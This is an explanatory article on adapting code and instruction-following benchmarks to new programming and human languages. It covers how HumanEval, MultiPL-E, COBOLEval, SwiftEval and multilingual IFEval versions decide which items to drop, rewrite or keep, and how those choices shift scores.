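# Filtering Benchmark Items for a New Target Language in LLM Evaluation

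## What makes a benchmark item valid for a new language

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score language models. The best-known code benchmarks consist of Python exercises, and many instruction-following tests were first written in English. To measure how well a model writes Rust or follows instructions in Japanese, evaluators often adapt one of these benchmarks to the new language, called the *target*. Some tasks don't work in the target language. A Python exercise may rely on a feature that Rust lacks, and an instruction to write in capital letters can't be followed in Japanese script, which has no capitals. The evaluator must drop, rewrite or keep such tasks, and each choice can change the score.

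Much of this work starts from HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. Each problem is an *item*, meaning one task with its prompt, reference and checker. The *prompt* is the text given to the model, here the opening line of a function and a short description in English, usually with an example or two. The *reference* is the answer treated as correct, here a working body for the function, though in other benchmarks it may be a specification or a proof. The *checker* determines whether an answer passes. HumanEval uses unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, which run the model's function on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected values. Problem 23, on OpenAI's dataset page, is a very small item. The task is to return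 the length of a string, the reference is the single line `return len(string)`, and the tests check that the empty string gives 0, "x" gives 1 and "asdasnakj" gives 9.

A model's answer can be correct without resembling the reference solution. Chen and colleagues rejected scoring by textual similarity because many different programs do the same job, and they found that their model's wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than its right ones did. Because the benchmark scores answers only by running tests, it can be ported to another language without reference solutions. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) does this by translating the function signature, description and tests from Python into 18 other languages. It doesn't translate the function body, which the model has to write. Each translator needs only about 200 lines of code. But without a reference solution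 in the target language, nobody has shown that any given item can be solved in that language.

People adapt existing benchmarks to new languages mainly because writing new ones is slow. In *SwiftEval*, Petrukha, Kurliak and Stulova (2025) wrote a benchmark from scratch for Apple's language Swift, with an experienced Swift engineer designing the problems. It has only 28 problems, which they attribute to the difficulty of writing them by hand. Cassano and colleagues also chose translation because most benchmarks gave programmers outside Python little information about their own language, and because using the same problems in every language makes scores comparable. A new Swift benchmark cannot show that a model is worse at Swift than at Python, because the problems differ as well as the language. The practice continues in *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement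 Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (2026), which translates the same 164 problems into 25 target languages.

### One item, several targets

Problem 103, `rounded_avg`, takes two positive integers n and m, averages the integers from n to m, rounds the average to the nearest integer and returns it in binary. For 1 and 5, the average is 3 and the answer is the string "0b11". If n is greater than m, there is nothing to average, and *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a version of HumanEval for the proof language Lean, describes the result as None, Python's value for "nothing". A Python function can return a string on one call and None on the next without declaring either. A Lean function must declare one return type, so *CLEVER* uses `Option String`, whose values are either `none` or a string wrapped in `some`. Rust also has an option type, and when MultiPL-E translates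 Python's optional values to Rust, it wraps the expected answers in the tests, so that a value v becomes `Some(v)`. As *CLEVER* describes it, then, the problem can be translated into either language without changing what it tests.

In the original, which *Predicting Code Coverage without Execution* (2023) reprints, the function returns the integer −1 when n exceeds m. A faithful port therefore needs a type that can hold a string or a number. MultiPL-E's C++ version, which Bud Ecosystem's *Bud Eval Datasets* reproduces, declares a union of a string and a long integer. The Lean version could have done the same, since Thakur and colleagues use such a union for another problem, whose answer is either a list of words or a number. Their use of `none` here is better Lean and a defensible change, but it makes the task very slightly different.

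The same item also has a rounding problem that type checking cannot detect. The average of 996 and 997 is 996.5. Python's `round` sends halves to the nearest even integer, so it returns 996, and the tests in the C++ version keep that answer. The standard `round` in C++ returns 997, so a model that reads "round to the nearest integer" and calls this function will fail. Petrukha and colleagues found the same mismatch among MultiPL-E's Swift problems, where 8.5 becomes 8 in Python and 9 in Swift. One example in the C++ item's prompt rounds 26.5 to 26, which hints that halves do not always round up, and a model can implement Python's rule by hand. The item is therefore solvable and the code compiles, but the tests reject a reasonable reading of the prompt.

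### Specifications, proofs and what "verifies" means

Unit tests check a program on a few inputs, while program verifiers and proof assistants can cover every input. Benchmark builders mostly port to three of these tools: Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier; Verus, a verifier for Rust; and Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. All three start from a *specification*, a formal statement of what a program must do that leaves the method to the programmer. It consists of preconditions on the program's inputs and postconditions on its outputs. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The precondition is that both lists contain only 0s and 1s. The postcondition is that the result also contains only 0s and 1s, and that its value equals the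 sum of the two input values.

A proof is a machine-checkable argument that a given program meets the postconditions on every input that satisfies the preconditions. Dafny and Verus use an automatic solver for most of this argument, and the programmer supplies hints where the solver gets stuck. In Lean, the person or model writing the proof does more of the work, using commands called tactics. A program "verifies" when the tool accepts the argument. For Verus, this means that the code satisfies its specification "for all possible executions", according to the Verus documentation.

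Verification guarantees only that a program meets its specification. If the postcondition is "true", every program that finishes without error meets it. Bursuc and colleagues used a language model to screen their translated specifications for this problem, but a manual check of a sample still found a handful with trivial solutions. A program can therefore pass verification without doing what the English description specifies. Reference solutions also take more work when the target language requires proofs, because somebody has to write the specification, the program and the proof. Himmel (2025), in *Collecting small program verification examples*, set up a volunteer project to do this by hand for HumanEval in Lean, with the aim of testing Lean rather than models. The project page, *Verified hand-written Lean solutions to HumanEval*, directs contributors to a table of the problems that still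 lack a solution.

### Five conditions an item can be in

An item is *infeasible* in a target language if no answer could satisfy it, or if it cannot be stated there without changing the task. One Python exercise in MultiPL-E's Swift set asks for an array of integers to be expanded into a tuple. Swift fixes the size of a tuple in advance, so the task has no solution, as Petrukha and colleagues point out. MultiPL-E cannot translate five HumanEval problems to C++ and Rust because the problems use types such as `Any`, which those languages do not have in Python's sense. Items can also be infeasible in languages without strict typing, such as JavaScript. HumanEval problem 92 asks whether three numbers are all integers and one is the sum of the other two, and a test expects "false" for 3.0, 4 and 7 because Python does not treat 3.0 as an integer. In JavaScript, 3.0 and 3 are the same value, so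 no function can reject one and accept the other. Feasibility also depends on the tool. Verus supports only a subset of Rust, so an item can be feasible in Rust but infeasible in Verus.

An item is *unverifiable* if the evaluator could not show, with the tools and time available, that its reference is correct in the target language. The label describes the evidence, so it can change when a tool improves or someone finds a proof. In an extreme case, a Python function that searches for the next prime Fibonacci number is easy to write and to test on small inputs. Proving in Lean that the search always ends would require knowing that there are infinitely many such numbers, and Thakur and colleagues note that no proof of this is known. They suggest giving the search a step limit, which again alters the task.

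An item is *defective* when its prompt, reference or checker is wrong, so that correct answers fail or wrong ones pass. The rounding tests in problem 103 become defective when they are translated from Python to C++. Other defects are already in the source. The prompt of problem 32, about polynomials, gives the coefficient of x² as `xs[1]`, while the code underneath uses `xs[2]`. This does little harm in Python, because the model also sees the code. But someone who writes a Lean specification from the English sentence alone would formalize the wrong polynomial.

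A *trivial* item is one that the target language's tools solve with no work from the model. For example, if an item requires a proof that a short Rust function meets its specification, and Verus's solver accepts the function with no hints, then an empty submission passes. An easy item still requires the model to produce an answer. *MMGist* (2026), an audit of 18 benchmarks that combine images and text, found that 49.7% of their items had average accuracy above 90% across 12 models. Those items are easy enough that they no longer separate strong models from weak ones, but they are not trivial.

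A model's failure on an item is a good reason to inspect the item but a poor reason to delete it. The item may be infeasible, or it may only be hard, and hard items have to stay in because they distinguish better models from worse ones. If no model has solved an item, the results alone don't show which kind it is. In the *MMGist* audit, all 12 models failed 695 of 23,250 items, and manual checking found 27.8% of those, roughly 193, to be defective. The defective share can also be a majority. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts an audit of 138 software-repair problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, in which 59.4% had materially flawed tests or descriptions. Neither figure is an error rate for the whole benchmark, because both audits checked items that models had failed.

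One accepted solution, from a person or a model, proves that an item is feasible, though not that it is free of defects. To show that an item is infeasible, the evaluator needs an argument about the language itself, like the one about Swift's tuples, because no number of failed attempts can prove it. Failures also go out of date quickly. Bursuc and colleagues report that models' success rate on one type of Dafny task rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. An evaluator who had removed the unsolved third at the start would have removed nearly all the items that showed this progress.

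An item with neither a solution nor an argument is best labeled "unverifiable" and kept separate from the rest. *HLE-Verified* (2026) does something similar with the 2,500 expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It sorts them into 668 verified items, 1,143 revised and then verified, and 689 published as "uncertain".

### The two errors of filtering

One error is to keep invalid items. If a fraction ρ of the items rejects every answer, no model can score above 1 − ρ. Petrukha and colleagues found eight Swift problems in MultiPL-E's HumanEval set that no model ever solved, for reasons such as a reserved word used as an argument name. If all eight were impossible to solve, a perfect model would have scored about 95%, but at least one of them, a rounding problem, was solvable, so the real ceiling was probably a little higher. Trivial items and defective items that accept wrong answers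 raise scores instead. *HLE-Verified* observes that the distortion is worse when the flaws are not spread at random, since they can then favour some models over others.

Dropping valid items is the opposite error, and it changes what the benchmark measures. If a model solves 120 of 160 items, it scores 75%. Removing 20 hard items that it failed raises its score to 86% (120 of 140) with no change in the model. Filtering can also change the subject matter, because an evaluator who discards every item that was awkward to translate into Swift may well discard the ones that test Swift's own features, and models differ on those features. GPT-4o scored 90.3% on the Python HumanEval and 88.9% on SwiftEval, which concentrates on Swift's features, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Coder Instruct fell from 88.4% to 40.0%. The two benchmarks contain different problems, so Qwen's drop is not purely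 an effect of the language, but a Swift benchmark without such items could easily have missed it.

Wrongly excluding a valid item seems more dangerous in practice than keeping an impossible one. Every model fails an impossible item, so someone eventually examines it. But others can't tell that a valid item was removed unless the evaluator publishes a list of removed items.

The evaluator first decides which items the target language can express, then checks that their references pass in that language, and then audits the ones that pass, because a reference can satisfy its checker and still be wrong. The remaining items are the *retained set*, which is the denominator of the reported score. The evaluator can use it to calculate how much the exclusions changed the result. A fair comparison between languages requires a *common set*, the items valid in every one of them. *No Resource, No Benchmarks,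 No Problem?* (2026), a study of nine programming languages, started from 161 HumanEval tasks, excluded 6 as too specific to Python, removed those missing in some of its languages, and compared models on 154. Finally, the evaluator publishes the item list with an *attrition table*, which counts the items lost at each stage and gives the reasons.

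## Deciding whether a task can be expressed in another programming language

To adapt a benchmark to a new programming language, evaluators usually write a translation program, run it on the whole set, and exclude the items it can't handle. They rarely judge items one by one. Some items are therefore excluded because of limits in the target language and others because of limits in the translation program. A person could often have translated an item that the program couldn't.

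### How MultiPL-E translates an item

Cassano and colleagues wrote a small compiler for each of MultiPL-E's 18 target languages. HumanEval's problem 136 illustrates what a compiler has to do. The function takes a list of integers and returns the largest negative integer and the smallest positive one as a pair, with `None` in place of either if it doesn't exist. One test calls the function with `[2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]` and expects `(None, 1)`.

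The compiler translates the function's signature, meaning its name, its arguments and, in typed languages, their types. Python lets programmers leave types out, but Rust and Java mostly don't. Many HumanEval problems state their types, and Cassano and colleagues added types to the few that don't. They also translated more than 400 exercises from MBPP, a second Python benchmark. None of those exercises states types, so the team inferred them from the test values.

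The tests are simple to translate because they contain only plain data, such as numbers, strings, lists and dictionaries. The compiler converts a list by converting each of its elements. For Rust, the expected pair becomes `(None, Some(1))`. JavaScript has no tuples, so the pair becomes an array. In R, a Python list could become either a vector or a list. R programmers mostly use vectors, but a vector can't mix types or contain other vectors, so the compiler uses vectors only for flat lists of one type. The compiler must also choose the right equality test. Python's `==` compares two lists element by element, but JavaScript's equality operators check only whether two arrays are the same object in memory, so the JavaScript tests import a comparison function from a testing library.

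The English description stays the same except for Python-specific terms. "List" becomes "array" in JavaScript and "vector" in Rust. Perl lacks Booleans, so the Perl version of problem 95 replaces True and False with 1 and an empty string.

The tests never run a reference solution, so the compiler can skip the function body, which could contain any Python statement. This keeps the compilers short. The one for Racket is 38 lines, and the longest, for Swift, is 479. Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues built a similar converter at Amazon using the same reasoning (*Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models*, 2023).

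Even when a task can be expressed in the target language, small choices in how it is translated can make it easier or harder. Perl functions receive their arguments in one unnamed array, so the compiler that translates items into Perl adds lines that name each argument. When Cassano and colleagues removed those lines, the success rate of OpenAI's Codex fell by 8 points. Switching to multi-line comments raised Codex's rate by 1.9 points in Racket and lowered it by 3.1 points in PHP.

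### What MultiPL-E leaves out

Three of the 164 HumanEval problems have a Python helper function in the prompt, and Cassano and colleagues dropped them from every language. Problem 32, the polynomial item whose description disagrees with its code, is one of the three. Such problems can be expressed in Rust or Java, and a programmer could rewrite a short helper function by hand, but their compilers translate only signatures, values and comments.

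Two other problems had randomized tests, which generate new inputs on every run. Cassano and colleagues kept these problems but replaced the tests with fixed ones. The five problems with types such as `Any`, which accepts any value, fail in some typed languages, so the set can shrink from 161 problems to 156.

To check whether their changes affected scores, they reran two models on the modified Python set. InCoder's score matched the published one exactly, and CodeGen scored 19.2% against a published 18.3%. This suggests that dropping and rewriting items made little difference, but it gives no information about the five items with untranslatable types, which are still in the Python set.

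Cassano and colleagues also left out C and SQL, although earlier researchers had tested models on both. They reasoned that these languages have no natural counterparts for the Python data types in the benchmarks. A C programmer can still represent a list as a pointer and a length, so many HumanEval problems surely have solutions in C. Excluding C is a judgement about how awkward the tasks would become in that language, and another evaluator could reasonably decide differently.

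### Where languages fail to match

Evaluators have dealt with missing and mixed types in at least three ways. One is to drop the item, as MultiPL-E does. Another is to use a more general type, as Athiwaratkun and colleagues do when an argument is a whole number in one test and a decimal in another. This keeps more items, but it would break problem 92, which depends on telling 3 from 3.0.

The remaining option is to use a catch-all type. Petrukha and colleagues found `AnyHashable`, which accepts most kinds of value, as an argument type in 27% of the Swift problems in HumanEval-XL, a benchmark that combines 12 programming languages with 23 natural languages. They argue that this breaks Swift's type system and confuses models. An experiment by Cassano and colleagues gives their argument some support. Codex's success rate fell by 2.5 points when every type in the TypeScript prompts was replaced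 with `Any`. A catch-all type keeps an item solvable but leaves out information that a programmer in that language would normally have.

Number ranges are easier to overlook, because the translated item compiles. Python integers can grow without limit, while most languages fix their size in advance. *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL* (Gordon-Hall, 2024) describes a port that stores each integer in a ten-digit field. HumanEval's problem 139 would be impossible under that rule. The task is to compute the product of the factorials from 1 to n, and for n = 7 the answer is 125,411,328,000, which has twelve digits. COBOL allows longer fields, so the evaluator could repair the item by changing one declaration. Floating-point rounding needs a similar repair, either by keeping halfway cases such as 8.5 out of the tests or by stating the rounding rule in the prompt.

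Libraries are a larger obstacle than HumanEval ports suggest. In *TransLibEval*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) counted only 7 tasks that depend on a library among the 164 in a 14-language version of HumanEval. They wrote 212 Python tasks around 53 popular libraries, and software engineers translated the tasks into Java and C++ by hand. The engineers could not agree on a translation for 12 tasks, even after the lead architect stepped in. Some of these used spaCy, a natural-language processing library with no equivalent in Java or C++. Others used TensorFlow, a machine-learning library whose interfaces differ greatly between languages.

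The loss of 12 tasks, or 5.7%, understates the problem because Xue and colleagues had already excluded any task whose function receives or returns a matrix or a custom object. Such values are hard to test in several languages. Even when the other language has a library for a task, the task may not have an equivalent there. In their list of example libraries, the Java counterpart to two image-processing libraries is Lucene, which searches text, and the C++ entry for language processing is a cryptography library. These may be mistakes, but an evaluator should check such pairs, since two libraries with different purposes can't support the same task.

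Dropping tasks that use libraries would also hide a weakness in the models. Xue and colleagues found that models translated code that uses libraries correctly less often than code from a library-free benchmark, with an average relative decline of 61%. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so libraries may not explain all of that decline.

Missing libraries can rule out even more tasks when the target is a command language. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) translated Python snippets into Bash, the usual command language on Linux, for *RedCode*, a benchmark that checks whether coding agents will run unsafe code. They removed 5 of their 25 scenarios, or 150 of 750 snippets, for compatibility reasons such as missing libraries.

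Some language-specific names and functions are trivial to adapt, while others rule the task out. One Swift problem uses the reserved word `operator` as an argument label, and the evaluator only has to rename the argument to fix it. Renaming can't fix the exercise that expands an array into a tuple. Petrukha and colleagues report critical problems with tuples in about 10% of MultiPL-E's Swift version of MBPP.

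Input and output conventions seldom make an item impossible to translate, but they add work for every language. A Python test can call a bare function, but Java requires a class around it, so Athiwaratkun and colleagues' converter puts a binomial coefficient exercise inside a class called `BinomialCoeff`. It also expands a one-line Python test into a small Java program that raises an error if the answer is wrong.

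### Why COBOLEval has 146 problems

In March 2024 Gordon-Hall announced COBOLEval, which ports 146 of HumanEval's 164 problems to COBOL. Gordon-Hall says COBOL has no functions, so each problem becomes a subprogram that shares a block of memory with the program that calls it. For every test, a calling program fills in the inputs, runs the model's subprogram and writes the result to a file. Strings have a fixed length of 100 characters, and arrays have room for 100 elements.

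Gordon-Hall explains that some of the 18 missing problems were dropped because the port leaves out those that accept or return types such as `Any` or `Dict`, Python's dictionary, which COBOL can't easily represent. There seem to have been other reasons too, because Cassano and colleagues count only five HumanEval problems with types like `Any` and three with dictionaries. Adding the three with Python helper functions brings the total to at most 11, which leaves at least seven unexplained. Gordon-Hall's table of type conversions covers integers, decimals, strings and simple lists, but not tuples, optional values or lists within lists, so some of the missing problems may have used those.

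The translator may also account for some of the loss. The documentation in zorse-project's *COBOLEval* repository describes the benchmark as the output of an automatic Python-to-COBOL translator. Gordon-Hall's announcement doesn't list the removed problems, so finding the ones a COBOL programmer could have translated by hand requires comparing the two datasets.

Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *COBOL-Coder*, used a stricter method and reached a different number. They wanted to test translation between COBOL and Java, which requires working COBOL programs, and COBOLEval has none. They had language models draft a COBOL program for each HumanEval problem, then refined the drafts through further prompts and manual correction. They counted a problem as suitable only if its program compiled and passed every test, which left 143 of the 164 problems.

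COBOLEval has 146 problems, but Dau and colleagues had passing programs for only 143, so they had none for at least three of the problems in COBOLEval. They attribute the 21 problems they lost to fundamental mismatches between the tasks and COBOL. A missing program is weak evidence of a mismatch, because it means only that the item can't be verified. The two teams may also have adapted some tasks differently.

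Removing the tasks that models failed would have been a much worse filter. Gordon-Hall reports that GPT-4 solved about 10% of COBOLEval and that more than half of its programs didn't compile. Two years later, a model that Dau and colleagues trained on COBOL solved 49%.

### Converting every task to standard input and output

An evaluator can avoid most of these mismatches by having the model write a complete program instead of a function for the tests to call. The program reads its input as text from standard input and prints its answer as text to standard output. Nearly every language supports both.

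*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny et al., 2026) uses this format to extend LiveCodeBench from Python to twelve languages, including C++, Java, Rust, Go and Scala. LiveCodeBench is a growing collection of programming-contest problems, each dated so that evaluators can test a model on problems newer than its training data.

Problems from two of the benchmark's three sources, AtCoder and Codeforces, already use text input and output. LeetCode problems require a Python function, so Ivanova and colleagues wrote a program to convert their tests to text. It writes a list as numbers separated by spaces, and a table as the number of rows followed by each row on its own line. In one LeetCode problem, the inputs are the list `[3, 2, 2]` and the number 2, and the correct answer is 3. The converted test supplies "3 2 2" on one line and "2" on the next, and checks that the program prints "3". The same test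 works for all twelve languages, and only the language named in the prompt changes.

Ivanova and colleagues lost no tasks in the conversion, and the full set has 1,055. The format removes the need for argument types, optional wrappers, equality functions, Java classes and COBOL memory blocks. It can also make problem 92 usable in JavaScript, because a program that reads text can tell "3.0" from "3". However, the item would then test how well a model inspects text more than how well it handles number types.

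However, the source of the tasks is a large part of the reason none were lost. LiveCodeBench's maintainers had already left out problems with several valid answers and problems that require the program to build a particular data structure. Contest sites also accept solutions in many languages, so problem writers avoid features peculiar to one. Ivanova and colleagues inspected about 500 tasks by hand and found none that depended on the language. An evaluator who converted HumanEval in the same way should expect to lose some tasks, because it was written for Python alone.

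The format also changes what the benchmark measures. The model no longer has to match a given function signature, choose suitable types for its result or return a value that other code can use. Instead, it has to parse input text, which takes more code in Java than in Python. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that a model may fail because it misreads the input format or misformats its output, and that the conversion may affect some languages more than others. Contest problems also leave out much of ordinary programming, such as working with existing code.

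To check that the conversion adds no difficulty, they compared their Python scores with published LiveCodeBench scores. They found an average difference of about three points, which they attributed to natural variation. But 16 of their 17 scores are lower than the published ones, by as much as 8.6 points, and chance would rarely produce such a lopsided result. Different model settings or the new format could explain it.

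### Dropping, rewriting or changing the format

Dropping an item takes the least work and leaves the remaining items unchanged. It is the right choice when the missing feature is the subject of the item, as with the Swift tuple exercise or a spaCy task in C++, because a rewritten version would be a different item under the same number. Dropping items also reduces coverage. If COBOLEval excludes every dictionary problem, its score doesn't measure performance on such problems, even though a COBOL programmer can solve them by keeping keys and values in two parallel arrays.

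Rewriting an item is better than removing it when the obstacle has little to do with the item's subject. Such obstacles include reserved words, helper functions, randomized tests and short number fields. If a correct Python solution, translated by hand, would still solve the rewritten item, the rewrite has probably preserved the task.

Rewriting tasks for another language takes time. Xue and colleagues spent 200 person-hours porting 212 tasks to two languages, a little under half an hour per translation. A rewrite can also make a task easier or harder without anyone noticing. To check for this, the evaluator can run the same models on both versions in Python, if the new version still works there, and compare the scores, much as Cassano and colleagues did after changing HumanEval.

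Switching to text input makes sense when many items fail because of function calls and types, especially if the evaluator plans to cover several languages. The switch should apply to the whole set, because otherwise only some items would test the reading of text. The evaluator also has to measure the Python scores again, since published scores come from the old format. A simpler variant is to keep only the tasks that already use text. Ag-LiveCodeBench-X reuses such a subset of LiveCodeBench and adds languages such as Lua, R and Fortran (cited in Ivanova et al.). This approach needs no converter but drops the LeetCode problems.

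For a port to a single language, the best default seems to be rewriting items that are hard to translate, and dropping them only if what they test doesn't exist in the new language. Most of the exclusions in MultiPL-E, and perhaps many in COBOLEval, came from translators that could handle only simple cases. An evaluator with a few dozen difficult items has time to check each one.

### Valid items that miss the language

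Petrukha and colleagues argue that Python exercises, however well translated, test few of the things that make Swift different. Their benchmark, SwiftEval, has 28 problems that draw on Swift's static types and on features such as protocols, which list the operations a type must provide, and generics, which let the same code work with many types. The tasks are also more practical than HumanEval's and include comparing version numbers, running another program with arguments, and building a cache with a maximum capacity.

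Petrukha and colleagues gave 44 models 20 attempts at each SwiftEval problem, and the ranking differed sharply from the one on HumanEval, which uses Python. DeepSeek Coder Instruct 6.7B scored 78.6% on HumanEval but 17.5% on SwiftEval, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 68.0% and 81.3%. Of the 14,671 failed attempts on SwiftEval, 12,518 didn't compile. Scores also rose more consistently with model size than they had on HumanEval, with a correlation of 0.50 instead of 0.30 among models under 70 billion parameters. Petrukha and colleagues suspect that some small models had memorized HumanEval. All of these models are now old, but HumanEval scores would have been a poor guide for a Swift developer choosing between them.

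The results don't quite establish that translated tasks miss something, because a model that can't write Swift that compiles would also fail a Swift translation of HumanEval. Showing this would require running the same models on a repaired translation and on SwiftEval, and finding models that pass the translated tasks but fail the handwritten ones.

The small number of problems is another weakness. There are only 28, so each is worth 3.6 points. The reported margin for GPT-4o, ±2.6 points, is about what 560 independent attempts would give, but these attempts cover only those 28 problems. A different set of 28 could change the score by much more than 2.6 points.

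Translated tasks are still better for comparing languages. On Multi-LCB, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B scored 64.4% in Python and 2.8% in Rust, and a difference in the problems can't explain that gap. For choosing a model to write Swift, a handwritten set is better if it has enough problems. A set of 28 is large enough to identify a model that can barely write the language, but too small to show which of two good models is better.

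## Deciding whether an instruction applies in another human language

An English instruction can lose its meaning in another human language, much as a Python exercise can in Swift. This is easiest to see in IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether models follow instructions about the form of an answer. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced its 541 English prompts, each with one to three instructions that a short program can check. The instructions fall into 25 types, such as answering in capital letters, staying under a word limit or avoiding commas. IFEval is still in use, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) calls it a key benchmark.

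Each IFEval item consists of a prompt and one checker per instruction, with no reference answer. One item in a Hugging Face copy of the dataset requires a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, with at least 300 words, no commas and at least three highlighted sections. The checkers test those three requirements but not whether the summary is accurate.

Zhou and colleagues report two main scores: the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction (prompt-level) and the share of all instructions that it followed (instruction-level). In 2023 GPT-4 scored 76.9% at the prompt level and 83.6% at the instruction level. Both scores also have a "loose" version, in which an instruction counts as followed if the response passes the check either as written or after removing asterisks, the first line or the last line.

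### Letter case, word boundaries and punctuation

The three instructions in the Raymond III item need different treatment in Japanese. The highlighting instruction works unchanged because it uses asterisks. The ban on commas still makes sense, but Japanese has its own comma (、), and a checker that looks only for the English one would pass an answer full of Japanese commas. The evaluator has to fix the checker but can keep the instruction.

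The word limit is harder to adapt because Japanese doesn't put spaces between words. A program that splits text at spaces would count a long sentence as one word, so almost every answer would fail "at least 300 words" and pass "at most 300 words". Software can divide Japanese into words with a dictionary, but one program may treat 東京都 (Tokyo Metropolis) as one word and another as two, so the count depends partly on the program. Chinese and Thai have the same problem.

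Japanese, Chinese, Arabic, Hebrew, Thai and the main scripts of India have no letter case, unlike Latin, Greek, Cyrillic and some other scripts. Three of IFEval's instruction types depend on case: answering in all capitals, answering in all lowercase, and using a certain number of fully capitalized words. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that these types make up 89 of IFEval's 834 instructions. Word limits add another 52, so about 17% of the instructions are in doubt for Japanese.

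Sentence counts need a new checker in many languages. In the test code for IFEval's checkers (Google Research, 2024), a string of x's counts as four sentences because it contains two full stops, an exclamation mark and a question mark. Hindi usually ends a sentence with a vertical stroke (।), so a program that looks for English punctuation could count a whole Hindi paragraph as one sentence. Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026) therefore used a text-processing library designed for Indian languages in *IndicIFEval*, a version of IFEval for 14 languages of India and its neighbours. No library can fix instructions to start the answer with a given word, which they found are often unnatural or ungrammatical in these languages because their word order differs from English.

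### Removing instructions and adding new ones

Dussolle and colleagues covered French, Spanish and Japanese, with a native speaker on the team leading each language. The leads checked the 25 instruction types for any that didn't apply. They kept all 25 for French and Spanish, but removed the three letter-case types and the word limit for Japanese.

Each lead then added instructions specific to the language, which had to be checkable by a program and easy for a native speaker. Japanese mixes kanji, characters of Chinese origin, with two phonetic scripts, hiragana and katakana. The new Japanese instructions include avoiding katakana, writing all numbers in kanji, and following every kanji with its pronunciation. A character limit replaces the old word limit. The leads also had a language model draft new prompts, then selected and edited the drafts, so the sets aren't translations of IFEval's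 541 prompts.

| Language | Types kept from IFEval | Types added | Total types | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (IFEval) | 25 | 0 | 25 | 541 |
| Spanish | 25 | 5 | 30 | 115 |
| French | 25 | 5 | 30 | 235 |
| Japanese | 21 | 12 | 33 | 172 |

All eight models that Dussolle and colleagues tested scored lowest in Japanese. OpenAI's o1 followed 86.7% of the instructions in English and 75.7% in Japanese. But it scored 84.8% on the Japanese instructions whose types also appear in IFEval, so most of its apparent weakness in Japanese came from the 12 added types.

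The added types also changed which model came first. On the shared types, o1 beat Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 84.8% to 81.2%. On the new ones, Sonnet won by 70.5% to 61.4%, which put it ahead overall by 77.0% to 75.7%, a lead of three instructions out of 226. If the team had removed the four inapplicable types without adding new ones, it would have reported o1 as the better model in Japanese.

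The ten types with the lowest average scores were all new. Models managed to avoid katakana only 14.3% of the time, and they never produced the required number of ñ's in Spanish. The ñ result comes from four prompts, but eight models failed all of them.

New instructions can also be ambiguous. One Spanish prompt allows at most five words with accents. An answer from Qwen 2.5 uses "cómo" twice, so it has six such words if the repeat counts and five if it doesn't. Dussolle and colleagues mark the answer as a failure but say it has five, which the prompt allows.

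### Keeping all 541 items

In *Marco-Bench-MIF*, Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) adapted IFEval's items instead of removing any, and report 541 items in each of 30 languages, including English. They translated the prompts with Google Translate, had professional translators correct the results, and used language models to look for remaining errors.

They then adapted the content by replacing names and places, moving scenarios to familiar settings, and rephrasing requests in the style of the language. For India, a story about a child celebrating Thanksgiving can become one about Diwali. Language models made these changes, three models voted on each result, and a person reviewed any that the majority rejected. Finally, the team checked parts that often break in translation, such as keywords, closing phrases and letter case.

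Zeng and colleagues made a fully adapted version and a machine-translated version for Arabic, Chinese, Malay, Spanish and Yoruba. In the other 24 languages, they fully adapted the items with a single formatting instruction, but only a sample of some other kinds of items.

Zeng and colleagues say that instructions about capital letters need modifying for Chinese, but they don't name a replacement. They still report letter-case scores for both Arabic and Chinese, and they attribute lower scores in Arabic to the models' trouble with different scripts. Neither script has case, so those scores can't be interpreted without knowing what the adapted prompts required. They also list Greek as a language where capitals don't apply, although Greek has them, an error a native speaker would have caught.

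The paper's summary states that machine-translated items understate accuracy by 7–22%. The averages over 25 models are mostly much smaller. This table gives the adapted score minus the machine-translated score, in percentage points:

| Language | Prompt-level | Instruction-level |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | +2.5 | +1.9 |
| Chinese | +1.6 | +1.5 |
| Malay | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| Spanish | −1.3 | +7.8 |
| Yoruba | +2.4 | +2.1 |

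Individual models' scores changed more, with some rising and others falling. In Yoruba, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prompt-level score was 7.1 points higher on the adapted items, while GPT-4o's was 5.1 points lower. The Spanish averages are odd, because both scores should come from the same answers, and Zeng and colleagues don't explain why one rose by almost eight points while the other fell. Overall, adaptation seems to have changed scores by a point or two. It is unclear how much of that came from repairing instructions, since the team changed names, topics and phrasing at the same time.

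### Asking for the answer in English

Jayakumar and colleagues found another way to keep the capital-letter items. They added "Respond in English." to the start of each of these prompts before translating it into Hindi, so that the model would answer in a script that has capitals. Without that instruction, the translated prompt would no longer imply that the answer should be in English.

The instruction is now feasible, but it also tests whether the model can switch languages. Hindi scores on these items were 28 points below English scores, while the gaps for other kinds of instruction were 11 to 16 points. Jayakumar and colleagues read the failed answers and found that some models had continued in the language of the prompt, while others had switched to English but ignored the rule about capitals.

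Keywords caused other problems. One item asks for a haiku containing both "mom" and "mother", and the translation system turned both into the same Hindi word. In such cases, the team asked a language model for an alternative. Other keywords had to stay untranslated. If a prompt asks for an answer in German without the word "Flughafen" (airport), translating "Flughafen" into Hindi would make the ban pointless.

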